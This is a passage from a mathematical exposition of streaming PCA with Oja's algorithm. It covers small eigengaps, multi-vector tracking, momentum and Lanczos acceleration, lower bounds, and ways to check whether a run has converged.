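A rule whose steps keep shrinking also becomes slow to respond when the data change. Demir and Doğan switched to a different v₁ after 500,000 samples in 10,000 dimensions. AdaOja, and an older method that averages over all past samples, recovered much more slowly than the adaptive variant of INO-PCA. That variant was given the true overlap, so the comparison exaggerates its advantage, but shrinking steps delay recovery under every decreasing schedule. By the formula above, AdaOja's step at that point has fallen to δ = 0.1 for θ = 1. Escaping again from a random direction with steps of that size takes nearly half a million samples, even if they shrink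 no further. For data that drift, a fixed step can be the better choice despite its error floor.

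## What to do when the gap is small or zero

When λ₁ = λ₂, every unit vector in the plane spanned by v₁ and v₂ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ₁, so there is no single top eigenvector. When the two eigenvalues are close but not equal, v₁ exists, but a small error in A can change its direction a lot. The options are to accept a weaker result than v₁, iterate on several vectors at once, or use a method that needs fewer products with A.

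### How far an error turns the top eigenvector

The matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1.99) has the top eigenvector (1, 0). If an error in the data changes both off-diagonal entries from 0 to 0.005, the top eigenvector rotates 22.5 degrees to (0.924, 0.383). An error of −0.005 rotates it equally far in the other direction. If both diagonal entries are 2, any nonzero off-diagonal error, even 10⁻¹⁰, makes the top eigenvector (0.707, 0.707) if the error is positive and (0.707, −0.707) if it is negative.

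For a symmetric error E in any dimension, the Davis–Kahan theorem, which Chandler Davis and William Kahan published in 1970, limits the angle φ between the old and new top eigenvectors. A convenient version is

sin φ ≤ 2‖E‖/g,

where ‖E‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of E. The proof is short. Let u be the top eigenvector of A + E, with its sign chosen so that φ is at most 90 degrees. Since u maximises the quadratic form of A + E,

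λ₁ − uᵀAu ≤ uᵀEu − v₁ᵀEv₁.

The left side is at least g·sin²φ, because λ₁ − R ≥ g(1 − ρ²). The right side equals (u − v₁)ᵀE(u + v₁), which is at most ‖E‖ times the lengths of u − v₁ and u + v₁. Those lengths are 2 sin(φ/2) and 2 cos(φ/2), whose product is 2 sin φ. Dividing by g·sin φ gives sin φ ≤ 2‖E‖/g.

The table applies an off-diagonal error of 0.005 to 2×2 matrices with eigenvalues 2 and 2 − g.

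| Gap g | Actual turn | Largest turn the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29° | 0.57° |
| 0.1 | 2.9° | 5.7° |
| 0.01 | 22.5° | 90° |
| 0.001 | 42.1° | 90° |

In high dimensions the bound can be far too loose, because it allows for the worst case, in which the whole error acts between v₁ and v₂. In a 10,000-dimensional version of the earlier example, with eigenvalues 2, 1.99 and 1 for all the others, averaging xxᵀ over a million Gaussian samples gives an error with ‖E‖ of about 0.2. The bound on the sine is then 40, which is useless. But the entry of E that mixes v₁ with v₂ is typically only about 0.002, and it turns the top eigenvector towards v₂ by about 0.2 radians, or 11 degrees.

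If the second eigenvalue were 1.9999, the entry of 0.002 would be 20 times the gap, and the direction found within the plane would be essentially random. Getting the error back to 11 degrees would take 10,000 times as many samples.

### Two goals that do not need a gap

Choosing v₂ instead of v₁ in this example loses only half a per cent of the variance, which does not matter for many purposes. Gu and colleagues study two goals that allow such an answer.

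A run meets the weight goal when the squared components of w along all eigenvectors with eigenvalues below (1 − γ)λ₁ add up to at most ε, where γ and ε are chosen numbers between 0 and 1. Any mixture of the remaining eigenvectors is acceptable. If λ₂ is below (1 − γ)λ₁, the goal is the same as 1 − ρ² ≤ ε, so a run that reaches it has also found v₁ to within that tolerance.

The variance goal asks only for a Rayleigh quotient R of at least (1 − α)λ₁, for a chosen α.

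In September 2026 Gu and colleagues proved that Oja's algorithm reaches both goals with nearly the smallest possible number of samples. Apart from logarithmic factors, the numbers are

- V/(λ₁²γ²ε) + 1/γ for the weight goal,
- V/(λ₁²α²) + 1/α for the variance goal,

where V is the worst-direction variance of the samples xxᵀ. For Gaussian data V is about λ₁ times the sum of all the eigenvalues, or 20,000 in the example. The main term for the weight goal is the familiar V/(g²·error) with γλ₁ in place of the gap. The user picks γ, whereas the gap is a property of the data that the user rarely knows.

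Earlier analyses tracked the distance between w and a leading eigenvector, which fails when there is no single eigenvector to approach. In 2015, Shamir tracked the objective instead and obtained the first guarantee for Oja's algorithm without a gap. With n samples, the relative loss 1 − R/λ₁ is of order √(p/n), where p is about d for a random start. This bound, like Shamir's other guarantee, holds only with probability about 1/p. *First Efficient Convergence for Streaming k-PCA* then proved near-optimal rates that hold with high probability from a random start, for streams of single data vectors of bounded length. Gu and colleagues extended this to any stream of random matrices with average A, including batch averages and covariance estimates with random noise added to protect individual records.

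### Why λ₂ drops out of the proof

The growth-rate argument for a run with a gap compares λ₁ with λ₂, so it doesn't work when they are equal. Gu and colleagues instead compare the run's random matrix product B with its average C, as in the previous section. This comparison does not depend on which of the top directions is ahead.

Let P be the projection that keeps only the eigenvectors with eigenvalues below (1 − γ)λ₁, and let ‖·‖ now denote the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The triangle inequality gives

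‖PB‖/‖B‖ ≤ ‖PC‖/‖C‖ + 2‖B − C‖/‖C‖.

The square of the left side is the share of B's output that lies in unwanted directions. If the starting vector is random, the weight of the final w in those directions is at most this share times a factor that depends only on the accepted failure probability.

The first term on the right contains no noise. Each step shrinks every unwanted component relative to v₁, and after the whole run its square is at most d·exp(−γλ₁S), where S is the sum of the step sizes.

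The second term measures the noise, and the bound from the previous section, exp(V·Σηᵢ²) − 1, limits the square of ‖B − C‖/‖C‖. Because C is the average of B, the average of ‖B − C‖² equals the average of ‖B‖² minus ‖C‖². Each sample multiplies the expected squared size of B by at most an extra factor of 1 + Vηᵢ², which gives the bound.

The sample size follows from these two bounds. With n equal steps, reducing the starting point's contribution to the error below ε requires η = L/(γλ₁n), where L is about log(d/ε). The noise term is then Vnη² = VL²/(γ²λ₁²n), and setting it equal to ε gives n = VL²/(γ²λ₁²ε). The extra 1/γ in the theorem comes from requiring each step to be at most 1/λ₁.

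The variance goal needs one more idea. A w that meets the weight goal has a Rayleigh quotient of at least (1 − γ − ε)λ₁, so one could set γ = ε = α/2, but the number of samples would then grow as 1/α³. This conversion wastes a factor of 1/α because it charges all the weight below the threshold as if it lay on eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero. Most of the stray weight lies on eigenvalues just below the threshold, where it costs little variance. Gu and colleagues use the exact identity

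1 − R/λ₁ = ∫₀¹ ε(u) du,

where ε(u) is the weight of w on eigenvalues below (1 − u)λ₁. If w has weight 0.1 on an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.8λ₁ and the rest on v₁, then ε(u) is 0.1 for u below 0.2 and zero above, and the loss is 0.02. The bound on the noise part of ε(u) falls as u grows, so integrating it over all thresholds gives 1/α² instead of 1/α³. This settles a question that Jain and colleagues had left open.

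The guarantee for the variance goal holds with probability ¾. Running the algorithm several times and comparing the resulting vectors on fresh samples can raise this probability, since about V/(α²λ₁²) samples are enough to estimate a vector's Rayleigh quotient accurately enough. For the weight goal, the usual remedy of keeping a result close to most of the others fails, because two perfect answers can be perpendicular when λ₁ = λ₂. Gu and colleagues therefore give every run the same small set of random starting vectors, so that all the runs approximate the product of the same matrix C and those vectors, and their results can be compared.

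### The lower bound and the tests

No method can do much better, even if it stores all the samples. Gu and colleagues show this with a pair of 2×2 matrices like those at the start of this section. Both have eigenvalues λ₁ and (1 − 2γ)λ₁, but their top eigenvectors are so far apart that no vector meets the weight goal for both. For ε = 0.1, the angle between these eigenvectors is 55 degrees.

When V is small, each sample is one of two fixed matrices, and the two problems differ only in which matrix comes up slightly more often. Finding the right eigenvector therefore amounts to deciding which way a coin is biased. Detecting a bias of b takes about 1/b² tosses, and here b is of order γλ₁√(ε/V), so it takes about V/(λ₁²γ²ε) samples. For the variance goal, a vector with R ≥ (1 − α)λ₁ has a weight of at most ⅛ on eigenvalues below (1 − 8α)λ₁, so the same pair of matrices shows that V/(λ₁²α²) samples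 are necessary.

Gu and colleagues ran small experiments on Oja's algorithm. They used a 50-dimensional matrix A with top eigenvalues 1, 0.99 and 0.98, and drew the others at random between 0 and 0.95. Each sample was A plus a matrix of Gaussian noise, with V = 1. They set γ = 0.05, so any mixture of the top three eigenvectors was acceptable, and they counted a run as successful if its output had at most 0.1 of its weight outside those three. Over 100 trials, Oja's algorithm with η = 16/(30 + t) at step t did about as well as the top eigenvector of the averaged samples.

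This schedule was chosen from 42 candidates by measuring the error against the true eigenvectors, which a user would not know. The theorem's schedule has the same form, but its numerator here would be above 300 instead of 16. The tuned numerator is much closer to 20, the value from the simple rule η = 1/(gt) with γλ₁ in place of g. So the schedules from the previous section still look usable without a gap, but one test in 50 dimensions is weak evidence for the size of the constants.

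### Tracking several vectors

If v₁ and v₂ are hard to tell apart but both stand out from the rest, one can look for their plane. The usual method keeps a d × k matrix Q with perpendicular columns of length 1 and updates it with each sample by

Q ← orthonormalise(Q + ηx(xᵀQ)).

The orthonormalising step (a QR decomposition) goes through the columns in order, subtracts from each its components along the earlier ones, and rescales it to length 1. Without this step, each column would run Oja's algorithm on its own, and all would end at v₁ or −v₁. The step does not change the subspace that the columns span, so doing it every hundred samples or so is enough to stop rounding errors from making the columns indistinguishable.

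When tracking k vectors, the speed depends on λ_k − λ_{k+1}, the gap between the last eigenvalue inside the subspace and the first one outside. Pham and colleagues explain this by replacing the k columns of Q with a single long vector. It has one coordinate for every choice of k rows of Q, equal to the determinant of those rows. When A is known, an update multiplies this vector by a matrix whose eigenvalues are the products of k different factors 1 + ηλᵢ. The largest product uses λ₁ to λ_k, and the next largest replaces λ_k with λ_{k+1}. Tracking k vectors is therefore the same as finding one top eigenvector in a larger space, where the ratio of the second-largest eigenvalue to the largest is (1 + ηλ_{k+1})/(1 + ηλ_k). The algorithm never builds the long vector, which would have about 50 million coordinates for two vectors in 10,000 dimensions.

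Pham and colleagues' bound is the one for a single vector with this number in place of d and the new gap in place of g. It also has a constant that grows slightly faster than k. The error is the sum of the squared sines of the angles between the tracked subspace and the true one, which for k = 1 is 1 − ρ². With suitable steps the noise part is of order

σ_k²/((λ_k − λ_{k+1})²n),

where for Gaussian data σ_k² = (λ₁ + … + λ_k)(λ_{k+1} + … + λ_d). In the example with k = 2, the gap rises from 0.01 to 0.99. The summed step size that the bound requires for the start to fade falls from about 460 to 9, although the logarithm of the dimension has doubled.

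The table compares the main terms of the bounds for the example, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Aim | Main term | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ itself, with 1 − ρ² ≤ 0.01 | V/(g² · 0.01) | 20 billion |
| Rayleigh quotient of at least 1.98 | V/(λ₁² · 0.01²) | 50 million |
| Weight of at most 0.01 on eigenvalues below 1.2 | V/(λ₁² · 0.4² · 0.01) | 3.1 million |
| Plane of v₁ and v₂, with an error of at most 0.01 | σ₂²/(0.99² · 0.01) | 4.1 million |

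Once the plane is accurate, finding v₁ inside it is a two-dimensional problem. One projects each new sample onto the two tracked vectors, computes the 2×2 covariance matrix of the resulting pairs, and takes its top eigenvector. After n new samples the error is about λ₁λ₂/(g²n), which reaches 0.01 at about 4 million. So about 8 million samples in total can find v₁, while the one-vector bound requires 20 billion. That bound is larger because it treats the noise from all 10,000 directions as if every eigenvalue were as close to λ₁ as λ₂ is. This method does not help when λ₂ is 1.9999, because separating the two directions would still take 40 billion samples.

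The method stores kd numbers instead of d. Multiplying the vectors by a sample takes k times as many operations as for one vector, and each orthonormalisation takes on the order of dk² operations. One also has to choose k so that there is a clear gap between λ_k and λ_{k+1}. When there is no such gap, *First Efficient Convergence for Streaming k-PCA* gives gap-free versions of its guarantee. Under one of them, for samples of length at most 1, the i-th tracked vector has a Rayleigh quotient of at least λᵢ minus a chosen margin after a number of samples of order k divided by the margin squared. The paper also proves a lower bound that matches its sample count up to logarithms when λ₁ and λ_k are of similar size.

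### A plateau that has nothing to do with a small gap

Tracking several vectors can itself cause a plateau. Michael Biehl and Enno Schlösser analysed one in 1998 for Sanger's rule, which extends Oja's original rule to several vectors. According to *The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders* (2022), the update of each vector depends only on itself and the vectors before it, much as in Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation. In the notation used here, with yⱼ = xᵀwⱼ, the l-th vector moves by

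w_l ← w_l + ηy_l(x − y₁w₁ − … − y_l w_l).

*Optimisation of on-line principal component analysis* (Schlösser, Saad and Biehl, 1999) describes a very high-dimensional spiked model with several hidden directions. All the vectors first turn towards v₁ because it is the strongest direction. Once one of them has nearly reached it, the subtraction pushes the others away, and they turn to the weaker directions. If all the vectors share one step size, symmetries between them can hold the run on a long plateau. Slightly different step sizes, such as 0.1, 0.108 and 0.09 for three vectors, avoid this plateau.

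The hidden directions in that example have eigenvalues 2.56, 1.96 and 1.69, so none of the gaps is small. A run with one vector can stall only because of its start, its noise or its gap, but a run with several vectors can also stall for this reason, and changing the step sizes can fix it. *Specialization Processes in Online Unsupervised Learning* (Biehl, 1998), a related abstract, reports that learning the first component fast can erase almost all of the initial knowledge of the second. The second vector then has to start again from a poor position.

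Schlösser and colleagues also found that the overlap between two tracked vectors shows when to lower the step size. This overlap can be observed, unlike the vectors' overlaps with v₁ and v₂. When it starts to grow, the leading vector is close to its final direction, and its step size can begin to fall as 1/t. In their simulations, this schedule did considerably better than constant steps.

### Momentum and Lanczos methods

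When A is known or the data are stored, v₁ can still be found with fewer matrix-vector products. After k products, power iteration has multiplied the component along vᵢ by λᵢᵏ. The same products also give any linear combination of w, Aw, …, Aᵏw, which multiplies that component by p(λᵢ) for some polynomial p of degree at most k. The best polynomial stays small on all the eigenvalues up to λ₂ and rises as steeply as possible beyond them, as Chebyshev polynomials do.

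Momentum is the simplest way to use them. It subtracts a multiple of the previous vector at each step,

w_{t+1} = Aw_t − βw_{t−1},

starting from a random w₀ and w₁ = ½Aw₀, and rescales both stored vectors by the same number when they grow too long. Each component follows its own recursion, whose growth rate is the larger root, in absolute value, of z² − λᵢz + β = 0. With β = λ₂²/4 and no negative eigenvalues, the roots for every eigenvalue up to λ₂ have size λ₂/2, so all those components grow at the same rate. The component along v₁ grows faster, at a rate of (λ₁ + √(λ₁² − λ₂²))/2. The ratio between the two therefore shrinks per step by a factor of about

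1 − √(2g/λ₁),

compared with 1 − g/λ₁ for power iteration. With λ₁ = 1.01 and all the other eigenvalues between 0 and 1, a start at an overlap of 0.01 needs at most 38 products to reach 0.707. Power iteration can need 463.

If β exceeds λ₁²/4, which is 0.255 in this example, the component along v₁ also has roots of size √β, and the vector no longer turns towards v₁. The best value is λ₂²/4 = 0.25, so overestimating λ₂ by more than one per cent makes the method fail. A β that is too small only slows the method down, and β = 0 reduces it to power iteration.

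The Lanczos method does not need the momentum coefficient β. It makes the vectors w, Aw, A²w, … perpendicular to one another and returns the combination with the largest Rayleigh quotient. In exact arithmetic, this Rayleigh quotient is at least as high as that of any method that uses the same products with A, including momentum with the ideal β. To return the vector, Lanczos must store all the earlier vectors or compute them again. Rounding errors gradually make these vectors less perpendicular, so long runs need extra orthogonalisation.

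Jacek Kuczyński and Henryk Woźniakowski showed in 1992 that, with a random start, power iteration and Lanczos can reliably estimate the largest eigenvalue without any gap. To reach a relative error α, power iteration needs on the order of log(d)/α matrix-vector products and Lanczos on the order of log(d)/√α, whatever the other eigenvalues are. Their bound on the probability that Lanczos fails to reach this accuracy after k steps is 1.648·√d·e^(−(2k−1)√α). In 10,000 dimensions, an error of one per cent with 95 per cent confidence takes about 41 steps by this bound, compared with about 570 by their bound for power iteration. No fixed start can have this guarantee, because some matrices have a v₁ perpendicular to it. The result concerns the Rayleigh quotient, so it is the known-matrix counterpart of the variance goal.

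### What the square root cannot beat

Simchowitz, El Alaoui and Recht proved in *Tight Query Complexity Lower Bounds for PCA* (2018) that no method of this kind can improve on the square root in general. They hide a random direction in a random symmetric matrix and treat each product with the matrix as a measurement that may depend on all earlier ones. *On the Randomized Complexity of Minimizing a Convex Quadratic Function* (2018) states the result that finding the hidden direction takes on the order of log(d)/√(relative gap) products. The bound holds for randomised algorithms, however much computation they do between products.

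*On the Gap Between Strict-Saddles and True Convexity* (2017) had already shown that the log(d) factor is unavoidable even when the gap is large, so the long escape from a random start comes from the problem itself, not from gradient steps. *The gradient complexity of linear regression* (2019) shows that without a gap, reaching a relative accuracy of 1/s² takes about s matrix-vector products. This matches, up to logarithmic factors, the 1/√α products that Lanczos needs for relative accuracy α.

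These bounds are for the worst-case matrix and for methods that use A only through matrix-vector products, without reading its entries. A method may be faster on an easier spectrum. For example, Lanczos finds v₁ in two products if all the eigenvalues but the first are equal. Also, d products are enough to recover all of A. The square-root dependence on the gap requires A to be symmetric. *The Empirical Spectral Distribution of i.i.d. Random Matrices with Random Perturbations* (2024) proves that for non-symmetric matrices the number of products has to grow as log(d)/gap, which power iteration already achieves. Covariance matrices are symmetric, so this does not affect PCA.

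### Why noise removes most of the gain

With a stream of samples, the lower bound V/(g²·error) applies to every method, including accelerated ones. In Gu and colleagues' sample size, only the smaller term, 1/γ, comes from the number of steps a noise-free run would need. In the example with γ = 0.4, that term is 2.5 and the noise term is 3.1 million, so acceleration would save almost no samples.

Momentum also accumulates more noise. Suppose each product uses the average of a fresh batch of samples in place of A. Momentum carries each batch's error forward over more steps, relative to its speed. This raises the error floor by a factor of about √(λ₁/(2g)), by a calculation like the one for Oja's algorithm, so each batch has to be larger by the same factor to compensate. Since momentum divides the number of products by about twice that factor, the total number of samples falls by at most about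 half.

Acceleration is useful when the data are stored and every matrix-vector product uses the same samples. Each product then takes one pass over the data, and in the example with a gap of 0.01, acceleration cuts the number of passes from 463 to 38. The passes converge to the top eigenvector of the sample covariance, not to v₁, and sampling error determines the angle between the two. Running the method until its error is much smaller than that angle does not improve the estimate of v₁.

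## Checking whether a run has aligned, stalled or not yet started

Since v₁ is unknown during a run, one has to judge the overlap ρ indirectly, from the steepness of the objective at w, the size of the Rayleigh quotient, and the agreement between separate runs. Statistical methods can also put an error bar on the result. Most of these checks can look reassuring while w is still at its random start.

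### The residual

When A is available, the usual check is the residual ‖Aw − Rw‖, which measures the slope along the sphere. The slope is zero at every eigenvector, so a large residual shows that the run has not finished.

To see what a small one shows, write w = ρv₁ + su, where u is a unit vector perpendicular to v₁, s = √(1 − ρ²) and ρ is positive. The unit vector z = sv₁ − ρu is perpendicular to w, so the component of the residual vector along z is

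zᵀ(Aw − Rw) = zᵀAw = ρs(λ₁ − uᵀAu).

The difference in brackets is at least g, because uᵀAu cannot exceed λ₂. Therefore

‖Aw − Rw‖ ≥ g·|ρ|·√(1 − ρ²).

If the residual is a tenth of the gap, |ρ|√(1 − ρ²) is at most 0.1, so |ρ| is either at least 0.994 or at most 0.101. The vector is either nearly aligned with v₁ or nearly perpendicular to it, and you can't tell which from the residual.

In the spiked model with θ² = 1 and d = 10,000, a typical random start has an overlap of ρ = 0.01. Its residual is θ²ρ√(1 − ρ²), or about 0.01, and its Rayleigh quotient is 1.0001. A vector with an overlap of 0.99995 has the same residual. Stopping when the residual is below 0.02 would therefore end the run before the first step. The residual is small at the start because w is very close to the equator, where every vector is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. As the overlap grows, the residual rises to 0.5 at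 an overlap of 0.707 and then falls.

Whether a random start has a small enough residual to look converged depends on the spectrum. The residual of a random vector is about the standard deviation of the eigenvalues, which is only θ²/√d in the spiked model. If the eigenvalues were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the residual would be about 0.29, which is too large to be mistaken for convergence.

An upper limit on λ₂ removes the ambiguity. If R is above λ₂, the eigenvector expansion of the residual gives

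√(1 − ρ²) ≤ ‖Aw − Rw‖/(R − λ₂).

This bound is 0.01/0.0001 = 100 for the random start, which does not constrain the angle, as expected. It is 0.01/0.9999 for the aligned vector, almost exactly the true value.

A small gap also makes the residual misleading, because the residual is at most g/2 when w lies in the plane of v₁ and v₂. In the noise-free example with eigenvalues 2 and 1.99 and all others equal to 1, the residual at time 10 was about 0.005, while the angle between w and v₁ was still 61 degrees. The residual has to be small compared with the gap, so a fixed tolerance such as 0.01 is meaningless without an estimate of g.

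The residual is also hard to measure when only samples are available, not A itself. Averaging x(xᵀw) over m fresh samples adds a noise vector of length about √(d/m). For 10,000 samples in 10,000 dimensions, that length is 1, twice the largest residual possible in the example. A better estimate splits the fresh samples into two batches, computes a residual vector from each, and takes the inner product of the two vectors. The noise in the two batches is independent, so it mostly cancels. With 10,000 samples per batch, this estimates the squared residual to within about 0.01, which is accurate enough to recognise the middle of an escape, where the squared residual is 0.25, but not its beginning or end.

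### The Rayleigh quotient on new samples

The Rayleigh quotient R takes much less computation to estimate. Oja's algorithm computes the output y = xᵀw for every sample before using that sample to change w, so a running average of y² estimates R with almost no extra computation. For Gaussian data, an average over 10,000 samples has a relative standard error of about 1.4 per cent.

The baseline for the Rayleigh quotient R is the average eigenvalue λ̄, which is the average of ‖x‖²/d. Averaged over random directions, R equals λ̄, so a run whose R stays at λ̄ has probably found nothing. In the example with θ = 1, the difference R − λ̄ is about ρ². It exceeds three standard errors when the overlap reaches about 0.2, so the escape is detectable from R well before the run levels off. In the INO-PCA method of Demir and Doğan, the length of the vector gives a similar signal.

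A Rayleigh quotient R that has risen and levelled off does not show how well w is aligned with the top eigenvector. In the spiked model, R = 1.33 could mean that θ² is 1 and the overlap is 0.58, or that θ² is 0.33 and w is perfectly aligned. With a known upper limit on λ₁ and a lower limit on the gap g, one could bound the error by (λ₁ − R)/g. Without these limits, one needs a second run to tell the two cases apart.

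### Agreement between independent runs

Suppose two runs have different random starts and use separate data, and their final vectors have overlaps ρₐ and ρ_b with v₁. Up to sign, the overlap between the two vectors is

ρₐρ_b + √(1 − ρₐ²)·√(1 − ρ_b²)·uₐᵀu_b,

where uₐ and u_b are the directions of their errors. In the spiked model these are independent random directions, so uₐᵀu_b is about 1/√d. If neither run has escaped, the mutual overlap is therefore about 1/√d. If both have reached an overlap ρ, it is about ρ².

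For θ = 1, δ = 1 and d = 10,000, both runs level off at 0.58, so their mutual overlap rises from around 0.01 before the escape to near 0.33 (± 0.007). If the spike were weaker and both runs were perfectly aligned, the mutual overlap would be 1, so measuring it distinguishes the two explanations of R = 1.33.

The test detects alignment late because it measures a squared overlap. At half the threshold, after 46,000 samples, a typical run has an overlap of 0.11, ten times that of a typical start. The mutual overlap is then about 0.013, indistinguishable from the value for two random vectors. Agreement becomes clear only once ρ is well above d^(−1/4), which is 0.1 here.

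With three runs, one can estimate the quality of each run separately. Suppose the mutual overlaps are 0.30 between runs a and b, 0.24 between a and c, and 0.20 between b and c. Each is the product of two unknown overlaps, so

ρₐ² = 0.30 × 0.24/0.20 = 0.36.

Run a has an overlap of 0.6, and the other two have 0.5 and 0.4. This works when the errors are independent and all the mutual overlaps are well above 1/√d.

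The runs must not share their data. After the escape, two runs on the same stream receive the same noise, which pulls them together. Repeating Dey's one-step calculation for the overlap q between two such runs gives an average change of

(2δ + δ²)·θ²ρ²·(1 − q)/d

per sample, so q tends to 1. With θ = δ = 1, once both runs have levelled off, the difference 1 − q shrinks by a factor of e every 10,000 samples. Two runs from different starts would soon agree almost perfectly, although each has an overlap of only 0.58 with v₁. On separate data the same calculation gives q = ρ².

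Two runs that start at the same vector and take small steps agree from the beginning because neither has moved far, so their agreement doesn't show that either has aligned with the top eigenvector.

Splitting the data can leave each run with too few samples to align. With 120,000 samples and δ = 1, a single run is usually past the threshold, but two runs of 60,000 typically reach an overlap of about 0.22 each, and their mutual overlap is below 0.05. Agreement between runs also doesn't rule out an error common to all of them. If the data have a large mean that hasn't been subtracted, every run will find the direction of the mean, and the runs will agree closely.

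### Error estimates from the data

The statistical methods estimate how far w is from v₁, or how uncertain each entry of w is, rather than giving only a yes or no.

*Bootstrapping the error of Oja's algorithm* (2021) gave the first description of how the error 1 − ρ² is distributed across runs. The error is approximately a weighted sum of squared normal variables, one for each direction in which w can deviate from v₁. The weights depend on unknown properties of the data, so the paper estimates the distribution with an online bootstrap, which maintains randomly perturbed copies of the run.

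*Inference and Uncertainty Quantification for Streaming r-PCA* extends this to several eigenvectors and constructs the copies differently. Each copy processes the same samples but multiplies every update by an independent random weight with mean 1 and variance 1, for example 0 or 2 with equal probability. Near the end of a successful run, the error of w is approximately a sum of small contributions, one per sample. The difference between a copy and w is the same sum with random signs, so it has about the same spread. One can therefore measure the distances between the copies and w to estimate the distance between w and v₁.

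The paper tested this with n = 2,000 Gaussian samples in d = 100 dimensions, looking for three eigenvectors with 200 copies per run. Nominal 95 per cent regions for the rows of the eigenvector matrix contained the true rows 94.8 per cent of the time when the remaining eigenvalues fell off quickly, and 91.4 per cent when they fell off slowly and the gap was 0.29. The step size was 2·ln(n)/(ng), calculated from the true gap g. For Gaussian data, the theory for the total error also requires n to be much larger than d^(3/2), or one million when d is 10,000.

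The bootstrap assumes that the run has converged, and it can badly underestimate the error if the run has not. With θ = 1, δ = 0.1 and d = 10,000, the escape needs about 485,000 samples. If the run stops after 50,000 and the copies start from the same vector as the run, the overlap between a copy and w is about e^(−δ²n/(2d)), or 0.975. The bootstrap would then suggest an error of about 5 per cent, while the true error is above 99 per cent. Giving every copy its own random start would expose the problem, because the copies would then have almost no overlap with w.

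The bootstrap's other drawback is that b copies take b times the computation and memory of one run. Kumar, Pandey and Sarkar (2025), in *Beyond Sin-Squared Error*, avoid the copies. They run Oja's algorithm once on all the data, then again on many small batches from separate random starts. For each entry, they average the squared deviations of the batch vectors from the full-run vector within each group of batches, then take the median over the groups so that a few bad batches have little effect. They rescale the result from the batch size to the full sample size, using the rule that the variance falls as log(n)/n. The algorithm takes the eigenvalue gap as an input, because the step size depends on it.

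In their simulations in 2,000 dimensions, nominal 95 per cent intervals for the first two entries of v₁ contained the true value in 94 to 96.5 per cent of runs. Bootstrap intervals did so in 91.5 to 96 per cent of runs with 20 copies, which took about 20 times the computation, and in only 65 to 75 per cent with a single copy. The theoretical support for the intervals is weaker than these figures, because the proven bound on the error of the normal approximation includes a term that falls only as n^(−1/8), a factor that is still 0.18 at a million samples.

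The simulated data also made it easy for such small batches to find the top eigenvector. In one setting, coordinate i had a standard deviation of 5/i and neighbouring coordinates were strongly correlated, so most of the variance lay along one direction and a batch of 200 samples could find it. In the spiked model with θ = 1, splitting a million samples into three groups of 14 batches leaves about 24,000 samples per batch, far below the 92,000 that the fastest escape needs. The batch vectors would still be random, with an error of almost 1, but the rescaling would reduce this to a reported error of about 0.03 whether or not the full run had escaped.

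Kumar and colleagues applied the method to images of handwritten digits, one digit at a time, and compared the results with ordinary PCA. For eight of the ten digits, the error was between 0.07 and 0.20, and most of the 20 largest entries fell inside their intervals. For the digits 3 and 4, the errors were 0.32 and 0.53, and several of the largest entries fell outside. They attribute these failures to runs that had not converged. The failures could be detected because ordinary PCA is feasible with 784 pixels per image, but someone who needs a streaming method usually can't make that comparison. An interval is therefore worth computing only after other evidence shows that the run has escaped.

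### Bounds that hold at every step

A run on a stream has no natural end, so people tend to watch it and stop when it looks good. A small change between successive vectors, which is a common reason to stop, doesn't show that w has aligned. The change per step is about η√d for a typical random start in the spiked model, so with η = 1/t it falls to 0.0001 after a million samples in 10,000 dimensions even if w is no closer to the top eigenvector. A 95 per cent interval is valid only at one sample size chosen in advance, so someone who checks it repeatedly and stops at the first good value has more than a 5 per cent chance of being wrong.

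Bonnerjee and Ramdas (2026), in *A general recipe for data-adaptive anytime-valid envelopes for iterative algorithms*, construct error bounds that remain valid when a user monitors the run. An envelope is a sequence E₁, E₂, …, computable during the run, such that with 95 per cent probability the error is below E_t at every step t. A user can therefore stop at any time, for any reason, and still rely on the current bound.

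For Oja's algorithm, let Z = 1 − ρ² be the error and g₀ a known lower bound on the gap. The paper proves that one step changes the error to at most

(1 − 2g₀η(1 − Z))·Z + 3η²‖x‖²y² + noise,

where the noise has mean zero. The first term is the pull towards v₁, and the second is a cost that one can compute from the sample. The envelope follows the same recursion with the previous bound E in place of the unknown Z inside the brackets.

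The paper then bounds the accumulated noise at all times at once, using a gambling argument. A gambler who starts with one unit and plays a fair game has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever holding 20. Here the gambler bets that the noise will drift upwards, and any drift large enough to break the envelope would bring the gambler's holdings to 20 units.

The step size may depend on past samples but not on the current one, which rules out AdaOja because its step uses the current gradient. An earlier envelope from 2025 required steps proportional to 1/t and samples of bounded length. The new envelope also covers Gaussian data, if a bound on the average of ‖x‖⁴ is known.

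The envelope cannot track an escape from a random start. If the starting bound is 1, the factor in brackets is 1, so the envelope never shrinks. A typical random start has ρ² of about 1/d, so the bound could start slightly below 1. But the pull is then so weak that, in the example, the computable penalty exceeds it unless δ is below about 0.00007, even before allowing for noise. In practice the envelope needs a warm start with a guaranteed overlap, for instance from ordinary PCA on a first batch with its own error bound.

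In high dimensions, the envelope is loose even after a warm start. Its bound on the noise uses the full squared length of each sample, although only the sample's components along w and v₁ affect that noise. For well-chosen steps, the envelope falls roughly as ‖x‖⁴/(g²n), while the true error falls as σ²/(g²n). In the spiked model with θ = 1 and d = 10,000, ‖x‖⁴ is about 100 million and σ² about 20,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the run has an error of 0.02 after a million samples, but the envelope doesn't guarantee that error until about 5 billion. The difference is much smaller when a few directions carry most of the variance, as with eigenvalues 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on.

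The paper's main experiments are on other algorithms, so it is still unclear how tight its envelopes are for PCA in practice. In a five-dimensional regression problem, the sharpest envelope was about 120 times the true squared error after 10,000 steps and about 30 times after 10 million.

| Method | What the user must know or supply | What goes wrong before the escape |
|---|---|---|
| Residual | A, and an upper limit on λ₂ | Can be as small as after convergence |
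| Agreement between runs | Separate data and separate starts | Stays near 1/√d, as it should |
| Bootstrap | A step size matched to the gap | Can report a small error if the copies share a start |
| Entrywise intervals | The gap, and batches large enough to converge | Rescaling turns a total failure into a small error |
| Envelope valid at every step | A lower bound on the gap, a bound on the data, a warm start | Stays at 1 |

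### Telling the conditions apart

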